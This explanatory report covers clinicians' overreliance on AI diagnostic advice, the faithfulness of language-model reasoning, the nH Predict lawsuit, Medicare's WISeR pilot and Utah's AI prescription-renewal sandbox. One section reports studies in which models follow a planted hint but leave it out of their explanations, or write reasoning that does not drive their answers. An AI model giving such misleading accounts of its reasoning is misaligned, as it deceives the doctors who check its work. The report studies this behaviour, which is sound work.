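Jabbour and colleagues estimated that the heat maps recovered 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost to biased advice. The confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2, so the maps may have had no effect or even done slight harm. Even at the top of that range, clinicians would have lost more than a third of the 11.3 points. The Hospitalist reports that the loss without heat maps came mainly from lower specificity, meaning that clinicians more often diagnosed diseases that patients did not have.

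Accuracy was slightly higher with heat maps, by 1.5 points with the standard model and 2.3 points with the biased one, so heat maps may help a little. But the safety argument depends on explanations helping much more when the advice is wrong, and the gain was only slightly larger with the biased model.

The maps failed even though they correctly showed that the model relied on irrelevant parts of the image. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that her team had considered this obvious and expected clinicians to notice. But to benefit, a clinician had to recognise that the highlighted area was irrelevant, infer that the prediction was unreliable, and disregard it. Someone who isn't a radiologist might think the model had detected something in the bones that she couldn't see. A prediction made on irrelevant grounds can also be correct, since some people over 80 do have pneumonia. Even a clinician who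 managed every step would only be left with her own judgement, which was right 73% of the time.

The experiment did not establish which step failed. The clinicians were also fairly young (median age 34) and answered a survey with no patient in front of them. Radiologists might have understood the maps better.

The figures allow a rough estimate of how much bias would cancel the benefit of AI advice. If *b* is the share of cases with biased advice, clinicians without heat maps break even when

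2.9 × (1 − *b*) = 11.3 × *b*

This gives a break-even share of *b* = 20%. Below that share, clinicians do better with unexplained advice than with no advice. With heat maps, the break-even share is 33%, but the difference could be due to chance.

### Physicians who received faulty advice from language models

A language model can explain its advice in sentences, which a doctor may find easier to judge than a colour heatmap. But a fluent explanation may also make a wrong answer more convincing.

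*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in which flawed AI advice worsened physicians' diagnostic reasoning despite their training in AI. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Reviewers who didn't know which group each physician was in scored the diagnostic reasoning. Physicians with error-free advice averaged 84.9% and those with flawed advice averaged 73.3%, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment.

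Physicians given error-free advice made the correct first-choice diagnosis in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those given flawed advice. If the flawed advice lowered accuracy only on the three altered cases, accuracy on those fell by about 29 percentage points. The advice was optional, but *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, in NEJM Clinician, reports that about 70% of participants in both groups used it. Because every physician had access to ChatGPT, the trial can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none.

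A doctor who agrees with wrong advice has not necessarily deferred to it, since she might have made the same mistake alone. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured how often that happens. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In some, an AI assistant displayed possible diagnoses with brief reasons. In the others, it generated suggestions that the doctor couldn't see.

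When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who couldn't see it. The 17-point difference is a better estimate of overreliance than the 55.8%, but it could be due to chance (P = 0.09). Across all consultations, doctors included the right diagnosis among their top three 74.6% of the time with the assistant and 62.3% without it. The benefit in practice is probably smaller, because doctors without the assistant were not allowed to look anything up. One author works for the company that makes the assistant.

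Neither trial compared advice with reasons to the same advice without them. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) came closer in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases from scans and short descriptions. Some worked alone, and the others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats.

| Format of the advice | Cases GPT-4 got right | Radiologists' gain over no AI, in points | How often radiologists followed wrong advice |
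|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 | 25.0–30.6% |
| Five ranked diagnoses, each with a short reason | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 | 63.3–80.0% |
| A diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 | 30.4% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. Their figures give that conclusion little support, because radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with a bare diagnosis. GPT-4 was also right in one more case out of 20 when it reasoned step by step. That alone could explain up to five of the 7.2 points between the two groups.

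Two further analyses were meant to account for this. One adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right and still found an advantage for step-by-step reasoning. The other included only cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format. It found no significant effect, but it excluded the cases where the format most affected GPT-4's answer. The trial is good evidence that asking a model to reason gives doctors better advice, but weak evidence that reading the reasoning helps them catch more errors.

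### Whether the written reasoning produced the answer

The reasoning a doctor checks may have had little to do with the model's answer. A language model produces text a word or part of a word at a time, and each piece depends on everything before it, so reasoning written before an answer can influence that answer. But the model may already be likely to give one answer before it writes any reasoning, and may then write the reasons that usually accompany that answer in medical texts. Training that rewards correct answers and plausible prose does not ensure that the written reasoning is connected to the answer.

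A model's stated reasons may be more closely connected to its real ones on some problems than on others. Massachusetts General Hospital's *The AI Black Box* (2025) distinguishes the intermediate steps a model needs to solve a hard problem from reasoning it writes out of habit. It warns that developers could end up with "explanation theater", in which the stated reasons are logical but not the real ones.

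To test whether a model's answer depends on a finding it cited, researchers can remove the finding from the question and check whether the answer changes. They don't need to see inside the model. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) tested six models this way on 150 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. In one case, GPT-4o-mini attributed a newborn's small jaw, cleft palate and heart defect to DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder, and cited five concepts in support. Removing the heart defect changed the answer, but removing the facial features did not. Three of the five concepts passed the test. Across all models and questions, only 23.3% of cited concepts did.

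That figure probably exaggerates the problem. If a patient has crushing chest pain, a typical heart tracing and a raised blood marker, a good doctor will diagnose a heart attack even if someone deletes one of the three, although all three were reasons. The test also counts random changes in the answer as evidence that a concept mattered. The least consistent model changed its answer about 27% of the time when the researchers repeated the same question, almost as often as its cited concepts passed the test (28%). Randomness may also partly explain why concepts passed more often when the answer was wrong (39.8%) than when it was right (21.2%), since models' answers tend to vary more on hard questions.

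Changing a detail is more informative than deleting one, because the researcher can look for the new detail in the reasoning. In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked the small model Llama-3.1-8B which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, then changed "acute" to "chronic" in the question. The model gave the same answer, and its reasoning still referred to the acute illness. Across 11 models with published weights, 72.9% of changes to severity, age, sex or the presence of a symptom neither altered the answer nor appeared in the reasoning.

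Keeping the same answer after a question was edited was usually acceptable. Two clinicians reviewed a sample of 197 edited questions and agreed that in 98.5% of them the edit had not clearly made the original answer wrong. The failure was in the reasoning, which described a patient other than the one in the question. In another test, Xu and colleagues deleted or altered steps of the reasoning and had the model continue from there. The typical change in accuracy was about zero, but the model still had the question and could have solved it afresh.

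Xu and colleagues call such reasoning "decorative", meaning it does not drive the answer. They distinguish it from reasoning that misdescribes what did drive the answer, and they accept that decorative reasoning may still help a reader check an answer. Most of the models they studied were small, and they had not saved the reasoning text for the three commercial ones.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) reports clearer evidence that models misdescribe how they reach their answers. It tested more capable models, ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers added a line to each of 100 exam questions giving a wrong option as the correct answer. The models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time, and ChatGPT-5's accuracy fell from 92% to 27%. ChatGPT-5 and Gemini almost never mentioned the added line in their explanations, while Claude mentioned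 it in about half of cases.

The model can reasonably follow the hint, since the user has presented it as fact. But leaving the hint out of the explanation is a serious fault, because it was the main cause of the answer. Similarly, if a referral letter names the wrong disease, the model might adopt that diagnosis and support it with symptoms from the chart. A doctor reading the explanation would then think that the chart had independently confirmed the letter.

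### The dispute over post hoc explanations

Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam had predicted much of this in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021). According to Afolabi and colleagues, they worried that users could imagine that a model reasons as they do and trust it too much, because explanations show which features mattered but not how the model used them. Rudin made this last point about heat maps. Ghassemi and her co-authors also object that knowing how a model reached its output doesn't establish that the output is right. They recommend thorough validation instead.

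Hatherley and colleagues accept that post hoc explanations only approximate a model's workings, but deny that this makes them useless. Human experts' explanations often don't match the mental processes behind their judgements either, yet doctors rely on them all the time. Scientists likewise learn from idealised models that are literally false. On this view, an explanation's value depends on whether it helps people use the system well. Hatherley and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and Yin in which explanations made users better at predicting how changes to a model's inputs would affect its output.

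The comparison with human experts has limits. A doctor can ask a colleague what she would recommend if the fever went away. Hatherley and colleagues give the example of a manager who says he is rejecting a proposal for lack of money when he is really worried about his own position. Lack of money may be a good reason, but finding the money would not change his mind. They concede that such justifications can't reliably guide action. A model that follows a hint but cites symptoms has the same defect, since correcting the symptoms might not change its answer.

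The best evidence for supporters of explainable AI is a study by Senoner and colleagues, in which radiologists looked for lung lesions on chest X-rays. Those who saw heat maps with the AI's predictions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate than those who saw only the predictions. They were also more likely to follow correct predictions and overrule wrong ones, and the argument that explanations make AI safer depends on clinicians doing both.

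Hatherley and colleagues do not discuss Jabbour's experiment, which points the other way. The difference in tasks may explain the conflict. A radiologist can check for a lesion by looking at the highlighted spot. Jabbour's clinicians had to decide which disease was causing respiratory failure, and they couldn't determine that just from knowing where the evidence was supposed to be. The participants differed too, since radiologists read X-rays for a living. If this is right, hospitals should test explanations separately for each task, and a regulator that required them for all medical AI would help clinicians in some cases and falsely reassure them in others.

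The dispute is partly about justification. Hatherley and colleagues argue that post hoc explanations can help a clinician defend her decision when she combines them with information about who built the system, how accurate it is and where it fails. That is plausible, but most of the support for her decision comes from the added information, which Ghassemi and her co-authors would want anyway.

### Designs that reduced overreliance

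Hatherley and colleagues suggest "cognitive forcing", which interrupts a user before she can accept the machine's answer. The software might make her wait 30 seconds or record her own diagnosis first. They also suggest offering several recommendations at once, so that she has to choose. They give no figures for how well either works with clinicians, and Spitzer's results give reason to doubt the second. Radiologists who received five ranked diagnoses followed a wrong first choice at least twice as often as those who received only one. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-4 made different mistakes in each format, but radiologists may assume that a list covers every possibility.

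Warnings about particular answers have produced better results. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians trained in AI six cases and optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, with serious errors planted in three of the recommendations. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, along with an accuracy score and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation. The score was the average rating from three language models of different families. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning than those who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

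The cues showed physicians which recommendations to doubt, but not how ChatGPT had reached them. The gain covers all six cases, so part of it may come from physicians trusting correct advice more. The trial tested the general accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so it is unclear whether either would work alone.

The traffic light depends on other models detecting the error. That may be easier when researchers have planted the error than when ChatGPT gets a difficult case wrong, because the other models could get the same case wrong too. A green light would then make the physician more confident in a wrong answer. Bolla and colleagues found that pairs of models chose the same answer 81% of the time but shared only about 9% of the concepts they cited, so agreement doesn't mean that the models found the same evidence. A hospital could test such a warning system on its own past cases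 by counting how many of the main model's real mistakes received a green light.

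## Algorithms that deny coverage: nH Predict and Medicare's WISeR pilot

A doctor can ignore a diagnostic program she doubts, but not an insurer's refusal to pay. The patient can still have the treatment after a refusal, but has to pay for it, and a patient who can't afford it goes without.

In August 2026, the BBC Science Focus article *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states* described Keith Magnuson, an 83-year-old in Seattle with a painful back condition. His doctor planned a procedure that included a steroid injection. Medicare, the US government's insurance for people over 65 and some younger people, refused three times to cover the injection. Magnuson eventually offered to pay for it himself, which could have cost him $600. Someone without $600 might have gone without the injection, and few families can pay for months in a nursing home themselves.

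Medicare comes in two forms. In traditional Medicare, the government pays doctors and hospitals directly. In Medicare Advantage, it pays private insurers to provide the coverage. Private insurers often require prior authorization, meaning that a doctor must get approval before treating a patient to be sure of payment. Traditional Medicare rarely required it before 2026.

### The lawsuit over nH Predict

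nH Predict is a program from naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth. It estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, for instance in a nursing facility, by comparing her with similar past patients.

Such a forecast can be accurate and still be a bad reason to stop paying. Suppose the program predicts 17 days for each of 100 similar patients, and their stays do average 17 days, but some recover in 10 days and others need 30. The forecast would help a nursing home plan its beds, but an insurer that used it as a cut-off would stop paying too early for everyone who recovers more slowly than average.

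Families of UnitedHealth members sued in November 2023, alleging that the company did use nH Predict this way. The case is named after Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who had broken his leg and ankle. His family says they had to pay for his nursing care after UnitedHealth stopped paying. The complaint alleges that UnitedHealth substituted nH Predict for doctors' judgement, pressed staff to keep stays within 1% of the forecast, and counted on few patients appealing. *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), filed in August, also alleges that members paid premiums for a claims review they never received.

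UnitedHealth denies this. It says that physicians employed as medical directors make every decision to refuse coverage, using Medicare's criteria, and that nH Predict only helps staff and families plan care. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants Response to Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) describes how its care coordinators use the program.

The court has decided which claims can proceed, but not who is right. According to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*, a federal judge in Minnesota allowed the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith to proceed in February 2025, and dismissed most of the others because federal Medicare law overrides them. Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* reports that the surviving claims rest on policy documents in which UnitedHealth promised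 that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions.

The lawsuit therefore depends on whether UnitedHealth's physicians judged each patient's case themselves or nH Predict's forecasts replaced their judgment. UnitedHealth could win or lose on that question regardless of how accurate the program is. The question would be hardest to settle if physicians signed every refusal but hardly ever departed from the forecast.

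UnitedHealth asked the court to limit the first stage of evidence-gathering to whether it had used nH Predict "in place of physician medical directors", in the words of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Amend Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2025). The court refused. In March 2026 it ordered the company to hand over documents about the algorithm, according to Health Law Weekly's *U.S. Court in Minnesota Says UnitedHealth Must Produce AI Details* (2026). The families had until 14 September to submit expert evidence for a class action, which would let them sue on behalf of other affected members. UnitedHealth filed its latest formal answer, the *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), on 4 September.

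No court has yet found that nH Predict decided anyone's coverage. Several of the patients have died, including William Hull, whose executors took over his claim in 2026. The lawsuit came too late to affect the care of those who died, but it may bring their families money.

### Why a 90% reversal rate is not a 90% error rate

The complaint also alleges that nH Predict has an error rate of about 90%, based on its claim that over 90% of the denials patients appealed were reversed. Even if the reversal figure is right, it covers only appealed denials, and the complaint estimates that about 0.2% of policyholders appeal.

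Suppose an insurer issues 10,000 denials. Patients appeal 100 of them and win 90. The reversal rate is 90%, but the share of all denials that were wrong depends on the 9,900 that nobody appealed:

| Share of unappealed denials that were wrong | Wrong and unappealed | Reversed on appeal | Error rate for all denials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 495 | 90 | 5.9% |
| 50% | 4,950 | 90 | 50.4% |
| 95% | 9,405 | 90 | 95.0% |

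More generally, if *a* is the share of denials that patients appeal and *r* is the share of appeals they win, then

*a* × *r* ≤ error rate ≤ *a* × *r* + (1 − *a*)

With *a* = 1% and *r* = 90%, the error rate could be anywhere from 0.9% to 99.9%. That range assumes every appeal was decided correctly. But an appeal may succeed because the doctor added a missing document, even though the original refusal was reasonable given the evidence available at the time.

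People who are very ill, confused or without family may be the least able to appeal, and some of them will have the strongest cases. The true rate is therefore not necessarily much lower than 90%, even if patients with strong cases are generally more likely to appeal.

A June 2026 letter from the Office of Rep. DelBene (2026) makes the same mistake. It cites a government inspector's finding that "75 percent of denied prior authorization requests" in Medicare Advantage were overturned on appeal. The 75% applies only to appealed denials, which were about 1% of all denials.

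A random sample of denials gives a much better estimate. For a 2022 report, the same inspector's office had physicians re-examine a sample of prior authorization denials by large Medicare Advantage insurers. They found that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules, a serious failure rate but far below 75%. The sample covers many insurers and treatments, so it can't show how often UnitedHealth wrongly ended nursing care. To estimate that, independent doctors would have to review a random sample of those decisions.

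### How a request moves through WISeR

In January 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, expanded prior authorization in traditional Medicare through a six-year pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). The pilot operates in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, with one technology company reviewing requests in each state.

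The pilot began with 13 services that CMS considers prone to fraud or overuse. They include steroid injections for back pain, electrical nerve stimulators, knee arthroscopy for osteoarthritis and, in some states, skin substitutes for wounds. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* states that the pilot excludes emergencies and services that would put patients at substantial risk if delayed. According to EFF, a digital-rights group that sued CMS for records, a June 2025 planning document lists cancer treatment and air ambulances as possible additions to the pilot.

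A doctor sends the contractor her records and her reasons for the treatment, and the contractor compares them with Medicare's existing coverage rules. CMS expects an answer within three days, or two if waiting could endanger the patient, according to its *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026). Before refusing a request, the contractor must have a clinician conduct a medical review and "confirm" that the request does not meet the rules. A doctor can also skip the request, treat the patient and submit a claim, but the contractor then reviews her records before Medicare pays.

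Jeremy Friese, whose company Humata Health reviews requests in Oklahoma, told BBC Science Focus that its AI "can only be used to say yes". If the software is unsure, a nurse or doctor decides. This is a safeguard, but the software still influences refusals because it selects which requests a human examines. A clinician asked to confirm a refusal may also be prone to automation bias. Magnuson believes AI refused his injection. Under CMS's rules, a clinician should have reviewed each refusal, but the published account of his case does not show how much the clinician relied on the software.

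The company that reviews a claim also has more authority than an adviser. In an opinion reproduced in congress.wiki's *Record* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, explains that Medicare's usual claims processor approves or denies the claim according to the company's decision. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) reports that the GAO concluded CMS had effectively transferred decisions about some claims to the companies.

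### What a contractor earns from a refusal

CMS pays a contractor a share of the money that Medicare saves when it refuses a request:

Payment = average cost of the service × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

The discount removes savings that Medicare would have made anyway through its ordinary checks. The quality multiplier depends partly on how accurate and prompt the contractor is. It is 100% for a contractor that scores at least 85 out of 100 on quality, 95% for one that scores from 60 to 84, and 90% for one that scores lower.

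Suppose a service costs $4,000 on average and the discount is 10%. A contractor earns nothing for approving a request for the service. For refusing it, a contractor with a high quality score earns 4,000 × 0.9 × 0.25 = $900, and one with the worst possible score earns $810.

CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* lists several features meant to discourage wrongful refusals. A contractor loses its payment if the doctor resubmits the request successfully or wins an appeal. It can earn only one payment per patient for a given service, however many times it refuses. It also has to cover the cost of reviewing every resubmission. CMS audits decisions and can withhold payment from a contractor or remove it from the pilot.

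These rules weaken the incentive but don't remove it. If *s* is the chance that a refusal stands and *c* is the expected cost of dealing with resubmissions, the worst-scoring contractor in the example still gains from a doubtful refusal whenever

*s* × $810 > *c*

If *c* is $50, refusing pays whenever the doctor has more than about a 6% chance of giving up or failing. The threat of removal could outweigh this incentive only if the audits are frequent and strict.

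CMS argues that the pilot protects patients as well as public money, because unnecessary procedures can cause pain, bleeding or infection. BBC Science Focus cites a Medicare advisory commission's estimate that Medicare spent up to $5.8 billion on services with minimal benefit in 2022. Doctors whose requests are usually approved can earn an exemption from review. In Washington, Virtix Health's *WISeR Model* (2026) sets the threshold at an 80% approval rate.

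The agency has some evidence that prior authorization can be safe. Its launch notice in the Federal Register (2025) cites an evaluation of an earlier programme for repeated non-emergency ambulance rides, which found no increase in deaths even though Medicare's reviewers had refused some patients' requests. But refusing a ride is different from refusing a treatment, and Medicare pays its regular claims contractors for the cost of their reviews rather than giving them a share of the savings.

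### Approvals, denials and delays so far

CMS had not released comprehensive data on WISeR by June 2026, according to DelBene's office, so the available figures are fragments:

| Where | Result |
|---|---|
| Texas, early 2026 | 62% of requests approved at first, 84% after a physician's review |
| Two contractors, first three months | More than 20,000 requests denied |
| Virtix (Washington), first three months | More requests denied than approved |

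Georgetown CHIR's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* cites a Washington Post analysis for the Texas figures. Of every 100 requests, 38 did not pass the first stage, and physicians then approved 22 of those. This suggests that the physicians were not simply endorsing the first result, and that the first stage was a poor guide to which requests deserved refusal.

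Critics contrast the 84% approval rate with the national rate of 92% in Medicare Advantage. The comparison is weak because CMS chose WISeR's services on the suspicion that doctors overuse them, so a well-run pilot would also have a lower approval rate. A high rate wouldn't prove much either, because Innovaccer, the Ohio contractor, planned to approve every request automatically until its software was ready, according to EFF's records.

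There are no programme-wide appeal figures. Yasamin Alazawi, who submits requests for a surgery clinic in Washington, told BBC Science Focus that her clinic had won every appeal it submitted. As with nH Predict, successful appeals are weak evidence about the refusals that nobody appealed.

The evidence of delay is much stronger. Hanson describes letters in which CMS confronted four of the six contractors between January and March. In New Jersey, 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for up to 23 days. One request elsewhere in EFF's records went unanswered for 83 days. In an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, procedures that used to take about two weeks to complete were taking four to eight weeks just to get approval. Doctors in Ohio reported patients crying in pain as they waited.

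The contractors mostly blamed a rushed start. Zyter, the contractor in Arizona, said that its problems were technical and did not affect clinical review. As Hanson points out, the letters do not establish that anyone lost medically necessary care. They also do not establish that the AI made bad judgements. Most of the documented trouble came from late letters, unfinished websites and unanswered phones, which could also have ruined a pilot without AI.

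The Senate voted 50–46 in July against taking up a repeal of WISeR, but a House committee had already approved a spending bill that would cut off its funding. That bill stalled, and the temporary law that keeps the pilot running expires on 11 December 2026.

### What a patient needs to contest a refusal

To contest a refusal, a patient has to know about it, know the reasons, have access to the records behind it, and reach someone with the power to reverse it. Neither system fully meets these needs:

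| Need | Ending of nursing care in Medicare Advantage | WISeR |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Written notice at least two days before coverage ends | A letter to the doctor with a copy to the patient, but some contractors sent letters late or not at all |
| Reasons | A detailed explanation if the patient appeals, but no duty to describe the part a forecast played | A detailed explanation, but CMS received complaints of blank or incomplete letters |
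| Records | Medical records, but the families suing UnitedHealth needed a court order for documents about nH Predict | Contractors must keep and share records for appeals, but little is public about their AI |
| Someone able to reverse it | An independent reviewer, through a fast appeal with a short deadline | The contractor's own clinicians, or Medicare's appeals system after treatment |

WISeR's greatest weakness is that a patient can't formally appeal when the contractor refuses a request. Her doctor can resubmit it any number of times and ask to discuss it with one of the contractor's clinicians, but that clinician works for the company that stands to lose its payment if the request is approved. To reach Medicare's appeals system, the doctor must first provide the treatment and submit a claim, which Medicare will deny. The patient therefore has to risk paying for the treatment before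 anyone independent looks at her case, which makes the right to appeal least useful to patients who can't afford that risk. Magnuson had his injection and was still waiting in August to find out whether he owed the money.

Jeff Marr, a health economist at Brown University, told BBC Science Focus that the contractors' AI is "a complete black box". A doctor may still be able to contest a single refusal without seeing inside it, because Medicare publishes the coverage rules and she can compare them with her patient's chart. Alazawi could tell that the stated reasons for refusals often didn't match the doctor's findings. Access to the software matters more for finding patterns across thousands of patients, such as a tendency to refuse one group more often. EFF asked for any tests of accuracy or bias, and in September it was still asking how the systems work.

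If the allegations are true, opacity would do more damage in the UnitedHealth case. A letter might tell a patient that she no longer needs skilled nursing when the real reason was that she had reached the end of the stay the algorithm had predicted. She could dispute the stated reason with evidence from her therapist, but she would have no way of knowing that a prediction had played any part.

### Laws that require a clinician to decide

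Some states have responded by requiring a human decision. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, allows health plans to use AI when reviewing requests, but only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. The software must consider the patient's own medical history and circumstances and can't rely solely on group data, so an insurer covered by the law could not use a forecast drawn only from similar patients as a cut-off. Regulators may also inspect the software. Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas passed related laws in 2025.

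These laws offer little help to patients in either system. WISeR is a federal programme, and federal law overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage insurers. In guidance from February 2024, CMS told these insurers that they may use an algorithm to predict how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, but may not stop paying based on that prediction alone.

A rule that a clinician must make the decision is easy to meet on paper, since she can sign a refusal after a few seconds' thought. Regulators could check whether clinicians are really reviewing cases by requiring insurers to report how long they spend on each one and how often they disagree with the software. Regulators could also slip in test requests that clearly meet the coverage rules, mark them as doubted by the software, and count how many of them the clinicians refuse.

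## Utah's pilot of prescriptions renewed without a doctor

Utah suspended some of the rules that require a clinician to renew a prescription, while other states were passing laws to keep clinicians in charge of coverage decisions. In January 2026, Doctronic, a company with a medical chatbot, began taking renewal requests from Utah residents for $4 each. One of its founders told Fortune (2026) that a prescription is almost always waiting at the pharmacy within 30 minutes. If the pilot goes to plan, most renewals will eventually go out without a doctor reviewing them.

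Utah did this through a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which a government waives particular rules for a company for a limited time. The company tests a product, and the government learns whether the rules still make sense. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, created in 2024, runs the sandbox. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency that enforces a rule must also sign any agreement to waive it. For Doctronic, that agency was the Division of Professional Licensing. The law firm Hooper Lundy reports that Texas, Arizona and Delaware have also created sandboxes, and that a US Senate bill would let AI developers obtain waivers from federal rules for up to ten years.

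### One request, step by step

Suppose a patient is about to run out of apixaban, a blood thinner. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties had signed in October 2025 despite its title, sets out what happens next:

1. She opens an account and proves who she is through an outside identity service.
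2. She photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose and checks that the name is hers.
3. The system looks her up in Surescripts, a network of pharmacy records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it passes her request to a doctor.
4. It asks why she takes the drug, whether it is working, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and any blood tests she was due to have.
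5. It compares her answers with clinical guidelines. It then either sends her pharmacy a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or transfers the case to a doctor with a Utah licence.

She can ask for a doctor at any point. Her pharmacist can see that the renewal came from an AI system and can send it back to a Doctronic doctor. The system may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance such as an opioid. The original list had 192 drugs, from vitamin E to heart failure medicines. The state has since removed flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills.

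The fourth step is the weak point, because there the system depends on what the patient knows. Pharmacy records list the drugs she collected but not her test results or her doctor's notes. If her kidneys have begun to fail and nobody has told her, she will answer every question honestly and the system will find nothing wrong. Jaiswal and three co-authors, writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in August 2026, found no evidence in the public materials that the system has access to laboratory results or physicians' notes. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) quotes their conclusion: "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see."

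This problem is different from opacity. A doctor who could follow every step of the system's reasoning would still find it sound, because none of those steps would include the missing fact.

### From full review to spot checks

The agreement hands control to the AI in three phases:

| Phase | Original threshold | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 patients | Every renewal, before the pharmacy receives it |
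| 2 | Next 1,000 patients | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | Cases the system transfers, and 5–10% of all renewals each month |

The state later tightened the first threshold. Each group of medicines must now reach 250 filled prescriptions separately, and the AI office must approve the move to phase 2. Separate counts matter because 250 safe renewals of allergy tablets would be no evidence that the AI can safely renew blood thinners.

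Even so, 250 is a small number for detecting rare errors. If a share *p* of renewals contains a serious error, the chance of finding none in *n* renewals is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% gives the highest error rate that a spotless record leaves reasonably possible:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

After 250 renewals without a serious error, the true rate of serious errors could still be 1.2%, and after 1,250 it could still be 0.24%. Fortune reports that the founders thought tens of thousands of patients might use the system in its first year. At a rate of 0.24%, 20,000 renewals would include 48 serious errors. The agreement names the measures that matter, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but doesn't set the score Doctronic has to reach.

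Phase 3 would catch few individual mistakes. If the system made ten harmful renewals in a month, a random 5% sample would miss all ten about 60% of the time, and a 10% sample about 35% of the time.

Doctors were still reviewing every renewal in July 2026, when *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported that the company expected to switch to full automation soon. The AI office's published answers, still online in late October, do not mention any group of medicines that has moved to phase 2 or any extension of the agreement, whose first term ended that month. Utah has authorised an autonomous system, but most of the public evidence about it comes from when doctors were checking its work.

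### What Utah waived and what it kept

The agreement suspends three kinds of rule. The Division of Professional Licensing will not treat the AI's renewals as practising medicine without a licence. It will not discipline a doctor merely because her name is on AI-handled renewals, provided she had no direct contact with the patient. Doctronic also does not have to create a medical record for each patient and make it available to the patient, as other telehealth providers must.

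All other state and federal laws, including privacy law, still apply, and anyone the system harms can still sue the company. Either side can end the agreement at any time, and the ordinary rules then apply again.

In return, Doctronic sends the state a monthly report. It must include how many requests the AI accepted and refused, how often doctors agreed with each kind of decision, users' complaints, and a random sample of cases without names. The company must also report any harm from a renewal "of which Participant becomes aware". That condition is a serious limitation, because a patient who bleeds internally will go to an emergency department, where perhaps nobody will ask who last renewed her blood thinner, let alone tell Doctronic.

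### The medical board's call for suspension

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter. They had learned of the agreement only after the service went live, although Doctronic had promised in its proposal to share its results with the board. They argued that a renewal is a clinical decision, in which a doctor considers the dose, side effects, new drug interactions and whether the medicine still works. Without this review, they wrote, patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

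The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the board's chair, Alan Smith, gave the example of a blood thinner, which can become dangerous if the patient has since developed a stomach ulcer. He said that when he sees people after six months, their medical situation has often changed.

The state refused the next day. The heads of its AI office and licensing division replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that the pilot already met the standard of care, because several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and a doctor was reviewing every renewal. They pointed out that the board's role is advisory and objected that its members had acted outside a public meeting.

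That addresses a worry about April 2026 but not the board's main objection. Doctors make the pilot safe in phase 1, but the later phases are meant to do without them. If the board is right that every renewal needs a clinical judgement, good results under full review would justify removing the reviewers only if the results showed that the AI makes that judgement as well as doctors do.

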